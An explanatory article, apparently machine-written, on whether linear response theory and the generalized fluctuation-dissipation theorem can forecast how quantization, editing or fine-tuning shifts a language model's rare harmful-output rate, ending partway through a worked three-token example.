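# Can linear response theory predict how small weight changes shift a language model's rare outputs?

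## What is to be predicted, and why are rare outputs the hard part?

Linear response theory, a branch of statistical physics, uses only observations of an undisturbed system to predict how the system's averages would shift if something disturbed it slightly. In the textbook example, a physicist watches how a speck of dust jitters in water and works out how fast it would drift under a weak pull.

Language models have averages too, and people often change their weights by training them a little further on new data, correcting a wrong fact, or compressing them to fit on a phone. The average at issue here is how often the model gives a harmful answer. In a well-trained chat model, that rate can be so low that ordinary testing finds no cases. Can a developer use samples from the current model to predict how the rate will shift after a small change to the weights?

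### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, a random draw picks the next token, and the process repeats. The probability of a complete answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

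p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula and treats the model as a stochastic process, with each answer as one trajectory, so that tools from physics can be applied. The model computes every factor as it generates an answer, so anyone who has the weights can get the exact probability of any given answer. Physicists can rarely do this with their own systems.

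*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's output distribution by its weights together with a decoding scheme, the rule that turns logits into choices. The main parameter in that rule is the sampling temperature T. The model divides all logits by T before applying the softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one (*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Lower temperatures favor the likely tokens, and at T = 0 the top token has all the probability, which is greedy decoding.

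The probability of a rare answer is very sensitive to temperature, so a reported probability of harm means very little unless the temperature is also given. If the opening token of a harmful answer has a logit 10 below that of a refusal, it is about 22,000 times less likely at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the gap doubles to 20, and the harmful opening becomes about 485 million times less likely.

Greedy decoding hides the tail altogether, because each prompt then has a single answer and the probability of harm is either 0 or 1. Cooper and colleagues give a neat example from a different problem, the leaking of copyrighted text. Given a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the model Llama 1 13B reproduces the next lines word for word about one time in seven under ordinary sampling, yet its greedy continuation is a different text. For linear response there is a further trouble. As the weights move, the greedy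 answer stays put until some top token changes, and then it jumps. A function made of steps has no useful slope. (Real greedy decoding is not even perfectly repeatable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models with five random seeds, and at temperature 0 the safety label still flipped on 5 to 12% of prompts, owing to floating-point effects on the hardware and to noise in the labeling.)

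### The harm rate

Someone or something has to decide which answers count as harmful. Call this the judge, and write it as a function h(y) that equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. In practice the judge is usually a second language model. The harm rate P is the average of h over the model's answers to one given prompt:

P = Σ p(y) h(y), with the sum running over all possible answers y

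When P is very small, "tail probability" is the better name. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity "elicitation probability". Because P is an average, linear response theory can in principle handle it.

This definition fixes the prompt, so all the randomness is in the answer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead decode greedily and draw the prompts at random, so their probability describes a population of prompts. The two probabilities can differ greatly because P depends on the prompt's exact wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model paraphrase harmful requests 25 times each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated a harm rate of 9.3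 × 10⁻⁷ for Phi-4. The worst paraphrase, which an ordinary user might have typed, had an estimated rate of 0.19.

P also depends on the judge, and judges disagree. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared an automatic judge with human labels on one small model. The judge classified 21.1% of replies as harmful, while 38.3% were harmful according to the human labels. Much of the gap came from replies that a length limit had cut off just as they began to comply. Judge errors are a bigger problem when harmful answers are rare, because false alarms can then far outnumber real cases. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 99% of the answers it flags are false alarms.

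### Small changes to the weights

A model's weights form a list θ, often of billions of numbers. A weight perturbation replaces θ with θ + εv, where the direction v specifies which weights move and in what proportion, and the size ε specifies how far they move. If v is the difference between a new model's weights and the old model's, then ε = 0 gives the old model, ε = 1 gives the new one, and ε = 0.5 gives a model halfway between them. The harm rate is then a function P(ε), and linear response concerns its slope at ε = 0.

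Quantization, or rounding, fits this description most literally. A 4-bit copy of a model stores each weight as one of sixteen values, so every weight shifts by its own rounding error, and the list of those errors is the perturbation. Kaya built a family of models by adding multiples of the real rounding error, from −1 to 2, to the original weights. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that rounding barely changes the scores of the model's most probable tokens. This is reassuring for typical answers, but a rare harmful answer usually includes at least one token that was improbable before rounding, and the finding does not cover such tokens.

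Editing means changing something specific that the model has learned, such as a single fact. The result is again a difference between two lists of weights, but a more structured one. In the small model that *Behemoth* (2026) studies, one edit by fine-tuning changed a layer's weights along fewer than 40 effective directions, out of a possible 256.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. Each training step moves the weights slightly to make the desired answers more probable, and v is the sum of all those steps. The weights can end up pointing in nearly the same direction as before. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared seven released base models with their instruction-following versions, and the cosine between the two sets of weights was 0.99 or higher in every pair. At a cosine of 0.99, an update at right angles to the original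 weights is about 14% as long as they are, which is not infinitesimal. An update's length also doesn't determine its effect. In one of Altaf's tests, a random update as large as the real one cut a model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 60% to 5%, while the real one had produced a working assistant.

### Why rare answers escape testing

If a model has probability P = 10⁻⁶ of giving a harmful answer to some kind of request, a million such requests yield one harmful answer on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A tester who draws 10,000 samples will see no harmful answers 99% of the time. Seeing none shows only, at 95% confidence, that P is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the true value.

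Measuring a change is harder still. Suppose a fine-tune raises the harm rate tenfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. A tester who draws 10,000 samples before and 10,000 after has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful outputs in either set, and will then probably report no change. If the rate only doubles, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, distinguishing the change from chance takes roughly twelve million samples from each model, for one prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about a thousand times.

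None of this would matter much if safety-trained models had harm rates of zero on most requests. Angell and colleagues tested whether they do, using 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, with no jailbreak wording to trick the model. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five open-weight chat models at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million answers. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, they also took one greedy answer per request. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

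| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a greedy test finds about five bad requests out of 313, while repeated sampling finds about 232. Across the five models, the greedy figures range from 0.3% to 16.6% and the repeated-sampling figures from 17.9% to 99.5%. Greedy decoding also does not distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, although their repeated-sampling figures differ by ten percentage points.

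The 74.0% is a share of requests, not a rate of harmful answers. A request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 has a P between about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, and a request that produced none may just have a smaller P. The judge is the weak point, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. With this many samples, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to make 63% of requests appear to produce harm, even if none did. The Olmo row offers some reassurance, because it is low enough that, if false alarms fall evenly across requests, the judge can be wrongly flagging no more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. It might wrongly flag other models' answers more often. Some of the 74% could be judge error, but the basic finding that many refusals are very probable rather than certain looks safe. The models are also small and were run without the filters that companies add to their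 products, so the percentages will not transfer to a commercial chatbot.

### The forecast

The task is to estimate the new P, given the original model, a prompt, a judge and a proposed small change to the weights, ideally without drawing many samples from the changed model.

The difficulty depends on whether the changed weights already exist. With a known change, someone has already made the 4-bit copy or finished the fine-tune, so v is known exactly. The developer can run the changed model, or compute the probability it assigns to any answer collected earlier. A forecast then has to be judged against plain sampling and importance sampling, which draws from another distribution where harmful answers are common and reweights the samples.

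OpenAI currently uses plain sampling at scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations up to the user's last message, let the candidate model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 20 kinds of misbehavior and several releases. According to the same source, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. These rates are averages over real traffic, not harm rates for a single prompt, but in both cases the number of samples limits how rare a behavior can be measured.

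Williams and colleagues also report that, for GPT-5.4, their simulation did not beat the prediction that every rate would stay where it was in the previous release. The simulation did better mainly where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A linear formula predicts no change when its slope is zero, and this prediction is a fairly strong baseline for any more complex forecast.

When a change is only planned, as when a company is deciding whether to fine-tune on a customer's documents, only the training data and the recipe exist. There is no changed model to sample, and v is unknown because it is the outcome of training. The forecaster has to predict where training will take the weights and then how that will affect P. A warning at this stage is also more valuable, because it could avoid the whole training run.

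A linear forecast of either kind can fail in four ways:

- The samples from the original model contain too few harmful answers to average over.
- The perturbation is too large for a linear formula.
- Nobody knows in advance which path training will take through the weights.
- The formula requires a score, meaning a derivative of a log-probability, and the estimate of that score is poor.

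## What does the generalized fluctuation-dissipation theorem say?

The speck of dust in the textbook example jitters because water molecules keep hitting it. The same collisions slow the speck down when something pulls it, so the jitter and the drag are related. In Einstein's version of this relation, the drift speed per unit of force equals D/kT, where the diffusion coefficient D measures how fast the speck wanders and kT is the thermal energy (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature). We can therefore predict how the speck will respond to a pull by watching it jitter without one. For example, if a speck at room temperature typically wanders 0.9 micrometers along a given direction in one second, a pull of one femtonewton will make it drift at about 0.1 micrometers per second.

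*Fluctuation-Dissipation* (Marini Bettolo Marconi, Puglisi and colleagues, 2008) reviews how physicists extended this result. Johnson measured the tiny voltages that appear across a resistor with no battery attached. Nyquist showed that at low frequencies the strength of this noise is proportional to the resistance, so one can work out from the noise how much current a battery would drive. In 1931 Onsager proposed that when a system strays from its average by chance, it returns, on average, in the same way as if someone had pushed it there. Callen, Welton, Kubo and others developed the modern fluctuation-dissipation theorem, named for the jitter (fluctuation) and the drag (dissipation), in the 1950s (Froyland, Giannakis and Peters, 2026, *Data-driven methods for computation of optimal linear response in high-dimensional dynamical systems*). Physicists now routinely compute viscosities and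 conductivities by simulating a liquid at rest and measuring its fluctuations (Franosch, 2026, lecture notes, *Fundamental problems in Statistical Physics XIV*).

All of this concerned systems in thermal equilibrium, where the probability of every state follows from its energy. The climate is not in equilibrium, because sunlight constantly drives it. In 1975 Leith suggested that if a suitable version of the theorem held for the climate, scientists could use the statistics of the present climate to estimate its response to a small change in forcing. The generalized fluctuation-dissipation theorem (GFDT) is such a version. It covers systems far from equilibrium, provided that their statistics no longer change over time and their probability density is smooth.

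### The derivation

The steps below follow Giorgini, Falasca and Souza (2025), in *Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation—Dissipation Theorem*, with one simplification: the noise is equally strong in every direction. Let x be the state of the system, a list of n numbers. It changes according to

dx/dt = F(x) + σξ(t)

The drift F(x) is the average velocity at x. White noise ξ(t) adds random jolts that are independent from one moment to the next, and σ sets their strength.

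Now imagine a huge number of copies of the system, each with its own noise, and let q(x, t) be the density of copies near x at time t. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂q/∂t = L₀q, where L₀q = −∇·(Fq) + ½σ²∇²q

The term with F carries probability along with the drift, and the term with σ spreads it out. Here ∇· is the divergence, or net outflow from a point, and ∇² is the Laplacian, which describes diffusion. After a long time the density stops changing, and this stationary density ρ(x) satisfies L₀ρ = 0.

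At time 0 someone begins to push, and the drift becomes F(x) + u(x)f(t). The vector u(x) gives the direction and relative size of the push at each state, and f(t) gives its strength over time. The Fokker–Planck equation gains a term −f(t)∇·(uq). Write the new density as ρ + δρ, where δρ is the small change. Since L₀ρ = 0, what remains is

∂δρ/∂t = L₀δρ − f(t)∇·(uρ) − f(t)∇·(u δρ)

The last term is a small push times a small change, so drop it. The derivation makes no other approximation.

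In the equation that is left, the push creates a slight surplus of probability in some places and a slight deficit in others. The ordinary, unpushed dynamics then carries this pattern along and blurs it. The change at time t is therefore the sum of the patterns from all earlier times t′, each evolved for the time since:

δρ(x, t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(t′) e^((t−t′)L₀) [−∇·(uρ)] dt′

Here e^(τL₀) stands for "evolve for a time τ without the push".

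Finally, let A(x) be an observable, meaning any quantity that depends on the state. Its average changes by the integral of A(x) δρ(x, t) over all x. To turn this into something measurable, define a function B by B(x)ρ(x) = −∇·(uρ). The pattern is then the stationary density with a weight B(x) attached to each state. Evolving it and averaging A amounts to this recipe: take a random state of the undisturbed system, record B, let the system run on, record A, multiply the two numbers, and average over many repetitions. So

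δ⟨A⟩(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(t − t′) f(t′) dt′, with R(t) = ⟨A(x(t)) B(x(0))⟩

B(x) = −∇·u(x) − u(x)·∇log ρ(x)

Angle brackets mean an average over the undisturbed system. R(t) is the response function, the effect on A at time t of a brief push of unit strength at time 0. The formula for B comes from the product rule. The gradient ∇log ρ(x) is the state score. It points toward states where the density is higher, and its length measures how steeply the density rises. If the push is the same everywhere, ∇·u = 0 and B is minus the score along the direction of the push.

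A push changes the probabilities of states but not their total, so the average of B is zero. R(t) is therefore the covariance between B and the later value of A. If states with a high B tend to lead to a high A later, the push raises the average of A.

Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues reach the same formula by a shorter route. Kick every copy of the system by a fixed amount Δ at time 0. The density shifts from ρ(x) to ρ(x − Δ), and the new average of A at a later time is exactly

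⟨A(x(t)) ρ(x(0) − Δ)/ρ(x(0))⟩

for a kick of any size, as long as ρ is nowhere zero. In other words, the old trajectories still serve, with new weights. Expanding the ratio for small Δ brings in the score and gives the GFDT. The approximation concerns only the density at the moment of the kick. The system itself can be as nonlinear as it likes.

A change to a system's parameters stays in place, unlike a brief kick, so Giorgini, Bischoff and Souza (2025), in *Statistical Parameter Calibration via the Generalized Fluctuation Dissipation Theorem and Generative Modeling*, treat it as a push that switches on at time 0 and never stops. The slope of the long-run average with respect to the parameter is then the integral of R(t) from zero to infinity. One long run of the original system is enough to compute this slope for every parameter. Their method also covers changes to the noise, though this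 makes B more complicated, and they list tail probabilities among the statistics to which it applies.

### The quasi-Gaussian formula

Everything in the recipe can come from data except the score. For most systems nobody has a formula for ρ, and estimating a density in many dimensions is hard. The traditional remedy is to borrow the score of a Gaussian with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ as the data:

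∇log ρ(x) ≈ −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), so B(x) ≈ −∇·u(x) + u(x)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)

This is the quasi-Gaussian approximation. It is only "quasi" Gaussian because the average ⟨A(x(t)) B(x(0))⟩ is still taken over the real data, which need not be Gaussian. If the data are skewed, the formula can predict that a uniform push changes the variance, whereas a method that assumes Gaussian statistics throughout would always predict no change.

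Giorgini and colleagues summarize earlier work showing that it often predicts shifts in the mean very well, even for nonlinear systems, but has systematic errors for the variance and higher moments. They address this by learning the score from data.

### A worked example

The simplest system with all the right ingredients is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a single number x that a spring-like drift pulls back toward zero:

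dx/dt = −γx + σξ(t)

The rate γ sets how quickly x returns. The stationary density is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s² = σ²/2γ, so the score is −x/s². For a uniform push, u = 1 and B = x/s². The correlation between x now and x at a time t later is ⟨x(t)x(0)⟩ = s²e^(−γt). With A = x, the response function is therefore

R(t) = e^(−γt)

A brief push shifts the average, and the shift then decays at the same rate as a chance fluctuation, as Onsager proposed. Under a constant force f, these shifts add up to f × ∫e^(−γt)dt = f/γ. A direct calculation gives the same value, since the average m obeys dm/dt = −γm + f and settles at m = f/γ. Here the answer is exact for a force of any size because the drift is linear.

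The observable A can also be the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether x exceeds a threshold a. If A(x) = 1 when x > a and A(x) = 0 otherwise, the average of A is the tail probability P(x > a), so the theorem applies to it. A doesn't need to be smooth, because the derivation differentiates only u and ρ. The judge h(y) is also a yes/no observable.

The calculation takes two lines. Given x(t), the average of x(0) is e^(−γt)x(t), so

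R(t) = e^(−γt) ⟨A(x) x⟩/s² = e^(−γt) ρ(a)

and a constant force f raises the tail probability by (f/γ)ρ(a). This makes sense: the force slides the whole bell curve to the right by f/γ, and what crosses the threshold is a thin slice of that width and of height ρ(a).

With s = 1 and a = 4.75, the tail probability is about one in a million. If the force shifts the mean by 0.01, which is 1% of a standard deviation, the formula predicts a 4.9% rise in the tail probability. The exact rise is 5.1%. So a shift that would be nearly invisible in the average changes the tail probability by about five times that percentage. The formula is already slightly off, even though this system's mean responds perfectly linearly.

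A Gaussian score can fail badly in a tail. Consider a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, with mean 0, variance 1, and the threshold a again chosen so that P = 10⁻⁶. Just after a brief uniform push, the true response of the tail probability is ρ(a), which here equals 1.4P. The quasi-Gaussian formula gives 10P, about seven times the true value, because the Gaussian score keeps growing with distance while the true score stays constant. The formula gives exactly the right immediate response for the mean, so testing it only on the mean would not reveal the error in the tail.

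### When the theorem holds

The derivation assumes that a stationary density exists, is smooth, and is nonzero wherever the push sends probability. It also assumes that R(t) decays quickly enough for its integral to be finite. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the total response f/γ grows without limit as γ shrinks, so a system that recovers more slowly is also more sensitive. *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* (Lucarini, 2026) describes the general version, in which a system whose correlations decay more slowly than exponentially is near a critical point, where even a tiny push can tip it into different behavior.

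Noise makes linear response much easier to prove because it smooths the density. In *A simple framework to justify linear response theory*, Hairer and Majda (2009) use this to prove that long-run averages have a well-defined slope with respect to the parameter for a broad class of noisy systems. Their proof requires that the influence of the starting point fade exponentially fast, that the system's short-term behavior vary smoothly with the parameter, and that extreme states not carry too much weight. *Some properties on the reversibility and the linear response theory* (2024) gives a detailed proof for Langevin dynamics, the standard model of a jittering particle, with forces that vary from place to place.

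Hairer and Majda's theorem covers observables that have a derivative, but a tail probability is the average of a yes/no observable, which jumps at its threshold. When noise acts in every direction, this is usually a technicality. The probability that x will exceed a after a short time is a smooth function of x's current value, so a theorem of this kind can apply to that function instead. This happens in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck example.

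Many chaotic systems without noise lose energy and settle onto an attractor, a set with zero volume. Such a system has no density ρ(x) in the ordinary sense, and therefore no score. Lucarini explains that the system's own fluctuations stay on the attractor, while a push generally has a component that points off it. Watching the undisturbed system gives no information about motion in those directions, so the response is no longer a correlation that an observer could measure.

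A slope may still exist. Ruelle proved that it does for smooth observables in uniformly hyperbolic systems, an especially well-behaved kind of chaos in which nearby states separate steadily along some directions and converge steadily along others. But the formula for the slope must use the derivative of A, because there is no smooth ρ to differentiate, and a yes/no observable has no derivative at its threshold.

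Baladi, Kuna and Lucarini (2018) took up this case in *Linear and fractional response for the SRB measure of smooth hyperbolic attractors*, with extreme events as their motivation. They consider the event g(x) > a, where g is some smooth quantity, such as a temperature, and a is not a value at which g has a peak, trough or saddle. Their first theorem is a weak guarantee. If P(ε) is the long-run probability of the event under a perturbation of size ε, then for every exponent α below 1 there is a constant C such that

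|P(ε) − P(0)| ≤ C|ε|^α

A small perturbation therefore has a small effect, but the effect need not be proportional to ε. The function ε log(1/ε) satisfies all these bounds, yet its slope at zero is infinite. Baladi and colleagues expect that examples without a slope at zero exist, but do not construct one.

Their other theorem restores true linear response when the threshold surface, the set of states where g(x) = a, consists of sheets that run close to the directions along which nearby states converge. The attractor can be very ragged along those directions, but it is smooth along the directions along which nearby states separate. Probability then crosses the surface along a smooth direction, so P(ε) has a slope.

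In a deterministic system, the most extreme events tend to violate this condition, so the guarantee is weakest for the rarest events. In two dimensions, the states where g is close to a smooth maximum lie inside a small closed loop, which cannot follow one set of directions all the way round. Porte (2017), in *Linear response for Dirac observables of Anosov diffeomorphisms*, notes that the weaker theorem needs no such alignment and so typically covers thresholds near a maximum.

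Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real systems. Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues argue that physical systems always contain a little noise, and that the density of a few variables out of millions will look smooth anyway. Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters (2016), in *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem*, find this reasonable for slow variables in systems with many time scales, but they point to atmospheric and ocean models whose statistics don't vary smoothly with their parameters. The theory is much clearer for Markov chains with a finite number of states. Lucarini notes that these have explicit response formulas and definite limits on how large a perturbation can be before the expansion may fail to converge. A language model that draws tokens at random from a finite vocabulary is closer to this case than to deterministic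 chaos.

### Van Kampen's objection

The physicist Nico van Kampen thought linear response theory rested on a mistake. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start a tiny distance apart separate exponentially, at a rate λ (the Lyapunov exponent). The difference between a pushed trajectory and an unpushed one is therefore proportional to the push only for a short time, roughly (1/λ) log(L/d), where d is the initial separation and L is the size of the system's normal fluctuations. Halving the push extends this time by only 0.7/λ. For the electrons in a metal, his argument implies that the response stays linear for one second only if the electric field is below 10⁻²⁰ volts per meter, yet ordinary wires obey Ohm's law, a linear response, at vastly higher fields.

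The standard reply is that the theorem concerns averages over many trajectories, which respond far more smoothly to a small push than any single trajectory does. The derivation linearizes the density, which spreads out and smooths over time, rather than individual paths. Kubo even argued that the instability of trajectories helps, because it mixes the system and so makes the distribution more stable. Similarly, changing one token can completely change the rest of a language model's answer, while the proportion of harmful answers changes only slightly.

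Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues cite simulations of an ion in liquid argon that support the reply. Researchers applied a force of about 10⁵ electronvolts per centimeter, and the results agreed rather well with predictions based on the undisturbed liquid.

Van Kampen's objection is partly valid when a response is measured directly, by running pushed and unpushed copies side by side and averaging the differences. Those differences grow exponentially and mostly cancel, so on a simple estimate the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as e^(2λt). The review calls this estimate conservative, and the actual error is smaller at short times. The GFDT avoids the subtraction because it uses only unpushed trajectories.

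### Can data show whether the response is linear?

If theory can't settle whether a system responds linearly, researchers can test it by perturbing the system by several different amounts, measuring the average each time, and checking whether the results fall on a straight line. Gottwald and colleagues studied how reliable this test is, using simple chaotic maps for which the right answer is known.

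One of their examples is the doubling map, which sends x to 2x and discards the whole-number part. They perturb it by adding ε sin(4πx) and take A = cos(2πx) as the observable. Although the map is deterministic, its stationary density is flat and therefore smooth, so the theorem applies. It gives a slope of −π, which matches the actual response for small ε.

By contrast, mathematicians have proved that the logistic map, a textbook model of population growth, has no linear response. When the map is chaotic, an arbitrarily small change in its parameter can make it settle into a repeating cycle, which collapses its long-run distribution onto a few points. Gottwald and colleagues fitted a straight line to averages from several parameter values and used a chi-squared test to check whether the deviations were larger than sampling noise could explain. They needed about a million observations to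 detect the failure of linear response reliably at 95% confidence. With fewer, an experimenter could easily conclude that linear response holds.

Smaller perturbations make a failure of linear response harder to detect, so finding a perturbation small enough that the data look linear is weak evidence that the theorem applies. Broad averages also hide the roughness of the distribution. An observable that focuses on the rough part can reveal it with far less data, but choosing one requires detailed knowledge of the distribution. The formula still gives a number when linear response fails, with no warning that anything is wrong. When Gottwald and colleagues applied it to a system without linear response, the result was wrong and depended heavily on how they had sampled the data.

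Such a test is even harder for a rare event, because so few observations contain it. A good straight-line fit is then very weak evidence that the tail responds linearly.

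## What does the theorem become for a language model?

A physical system takes time to respond to a push, but a language model's next answer comes from the new distribution as soon as its weights change. The response function R(t) therefore has no direct counterpart in a language model, but its integral over all times does, and this integral gives the total response to a constant push.

### From the response function to the harm rate

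Let ρ_ε(x) be the stationary density under a constant push of strength ε, and let φ(x) be the derivative of log ρ_ε(x) with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0. States that the push makes more common have a positive φ, and states that it makes rarer have a negative one. Seifert and Speck (2009), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem in Nonequilibrium Steady States*, show that the response function is

R(t) = −(d/dt) ⟨A(x(t)) φ(x(0))⟩

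Integrating from zero to infinity leaves the value of the average at t = 0 minus its value after a very long time. By then the system has forgotten where it started, so the average of the product has become the product of the averages:

∫₀^∞ R(t) dt = ⟨Aφ⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨φ⟩ = Cov(A, φ)

The formula no longer involves time. We can check it on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. A constant force f moves the center of the process's bell curve to f/γ, so φ(x) = x/(γs²). The covariance of this φ with the yes/no observable "x > a" is ρ(a)/γ, the same slope as before.

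Seifert and Speck's derivation covers systems that jump between discrete states, which suits text. The translation then goes term by term:

| In physics | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State x | Complete answer y |
| Stationary density ρ(x) | Probability p(y) of the answer, for a fixed prompt |
| Observable A(x) | Judge h(y) |
| Constant push of strength ε | Weight perturbation of size ε along v |
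| φ(x), the derivative of log ρ with respect to ε | Weight score S(y), the derivative of log p(y) with respect to ε |
| Total response, the integral of R(t) | Slope of the harm rate, dP/dε |

With these substitutions the covariance formula becomes

dP/dε = E[h·S]

where E is an average over the unchanged model's answers. Like B in the GFDT, S averages to zero, so E[h·S] is the covariance of h and S.

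Ordinary calculus gives the same result. The harm rate is Σ p(y)h(y). The judge assigns h(y) from the text alone, so changing the weights changes only p. Since dp/dε = p × d(log p)/dε = pS, the slope is Σ p(y)h(y)S(y).

For a rare output, the relative change is more useful than the absolute one. Dividing by P gives the log response:

d(log P)/dε = E[h·S]/P = E[S | harmful]

The log response is the average weight score among harmful answers. If it equals 3, a perturbation with ε = 0.01 raises the harm rate P by about 3% of its value, whether P is one in ten or one in a million. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula for rare events in general.

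The identity is much older than language models, so the GFDT gives developers no formula that statisticians didn't already have. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces the identity to work published in 1968 and 1969. Statisticians call it the score function or likelihood ratio method. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, it underlies the policy gradient, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists REINFORCE as another name for the same estimator. An engineer training a model with REINFORCE replaces h with a reward and moves the weights in the direction that increases the average reward. A forecaster uses the same derivative to predict how a weight change made for other reasons will affect harm.

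### A score that nobody has to estimate

Physicists need the state score because a push moves a system between neighboring states. Text has no such neighboring states, because it can't change from "cannot" to "can" in arbitrarily small steps. In *Concrete Score Matching*, Meng, Ermon and Choi (2022) point out that the gradient is undefined for discrete data and propose a substitute, the "concrete score", which measures how the probability changes from one item to its designated neighbors. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes how text-diffusion models, which generate text by refining a whole passage in steps, learn probability ratios of this kind.

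Forecasting the effect of a weight change requires neither the state score nor its substitute, because S(y) is a derivative with respect to the weights, which are continuous even though the text is discrete. A model that writes token by token computes its own log-probabilities, so a developer can compute S(y) by feeding the answer y back through the model, differentiating log p(y) with respect to every weight, and taking the dot product of that gradient with v. The gradient takes most of the compute, and training software already calculates it. The total compute is similar to that of one training step on the same answer.

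The derivative of log p(y) is exactly computable, with some caveats. It has to include the sampling temperature, since dividing the logits by T also divides their effect on log p(y) by T. If the model reasons in hidden text before it replies, that text is part of y. Rounding also matters if, instead of computing the derivative, the developer subtracts the old model's log-probability from that of a slightly changed one. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran identical models in two common 16-bit number formats and found typical logit differences of about 0.026. A weight change with a smaller effect than that can be lost in the rounding. Text-diffusion models are a more serious exception, because they generally don't give an exact probability for a finished answer.

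For an ordinary model and a known weight change, though, the score can be computed exactly, without a Gaussian or any other approximation, so better score estimation would not help. The forecaster still has to average S over harmful answers, which may be very hard to find. For a fine-tune that is only planned, the gradient of log p(y) can still be computed exactly, but the direction v is unknown.

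### One term per token

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the weight score splits in the same way:

S(y) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Here sₜ is the derivative of log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) with respect to ε. Physicists use the same method in simulations. In *Malliavin weight sampling* (2013), the program keeps a running total and, at each step, adds the derivative of the log-probability of the transition that just occurred.

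In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) works out which tokens matter by tracking the probability of harm token by token. Let Hₜ be the probability that the answer will turn out harmful, given its first t tokens. It starts at H₀ = P and ends at 0 or 1. Each new token can raise or lower it, but the average change is zero, because Hₜ₋₁ is already the average of Hₜ over every possible next token, weighted by probability.

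Now write h as P plus all the moves, and multiply by the sum of token scores. Most of the products average to zero. A token's score has mean zero given the text before it, so it cannot correlate with an earlier move. A later move has mean zero given the text so far, so it cannot correlate with an earlier score. Only products from the same position survive:

dP/dε = Σₜ E[Cov(Hₜ, sₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

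A weight change affects the harm rate through a token only if it shifts probability between candidates for that token that lead to different chances of harm. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to open with "Certainly" instead of "Sure". The token scores are large, but if both words lead to harm equally often, the covariance is zero.

The covariance is also zero once the outcome is certain. If an answer has already given dangerous instructions and nothing written afterwards could change the verdict, Hₜ stays at 1, and the remaining tokens contribute nothing on average but still add noise. *Computing sensitivity coefficients in Brownian dynamics simulations by Malliavin weight sampling* (2012) reports that the running total of such scores behaves like a random walk, so its spread grows with time. For a long harmful answer, a developer who knows where the outcome became certain can leave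 out later token scores and get a less noisy estimate of the same average.

### An example with three unlikely tokens

Suppose an answer is harmful exactly when it opens with three particular tokens, each with probability 0.01 given the ones before it. The probability of a harmful answer is then P = 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that a fine-tune, with ε = 1 for the finished model, raises the logit of each of these tokens by 0.5 at the step where it could be sampled.

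Adding 0.5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^0.5, or 1.65. This raises a probability of 1% to 1.638%, and three such increases multiply the harm rate by 1.638³ = 4.40.

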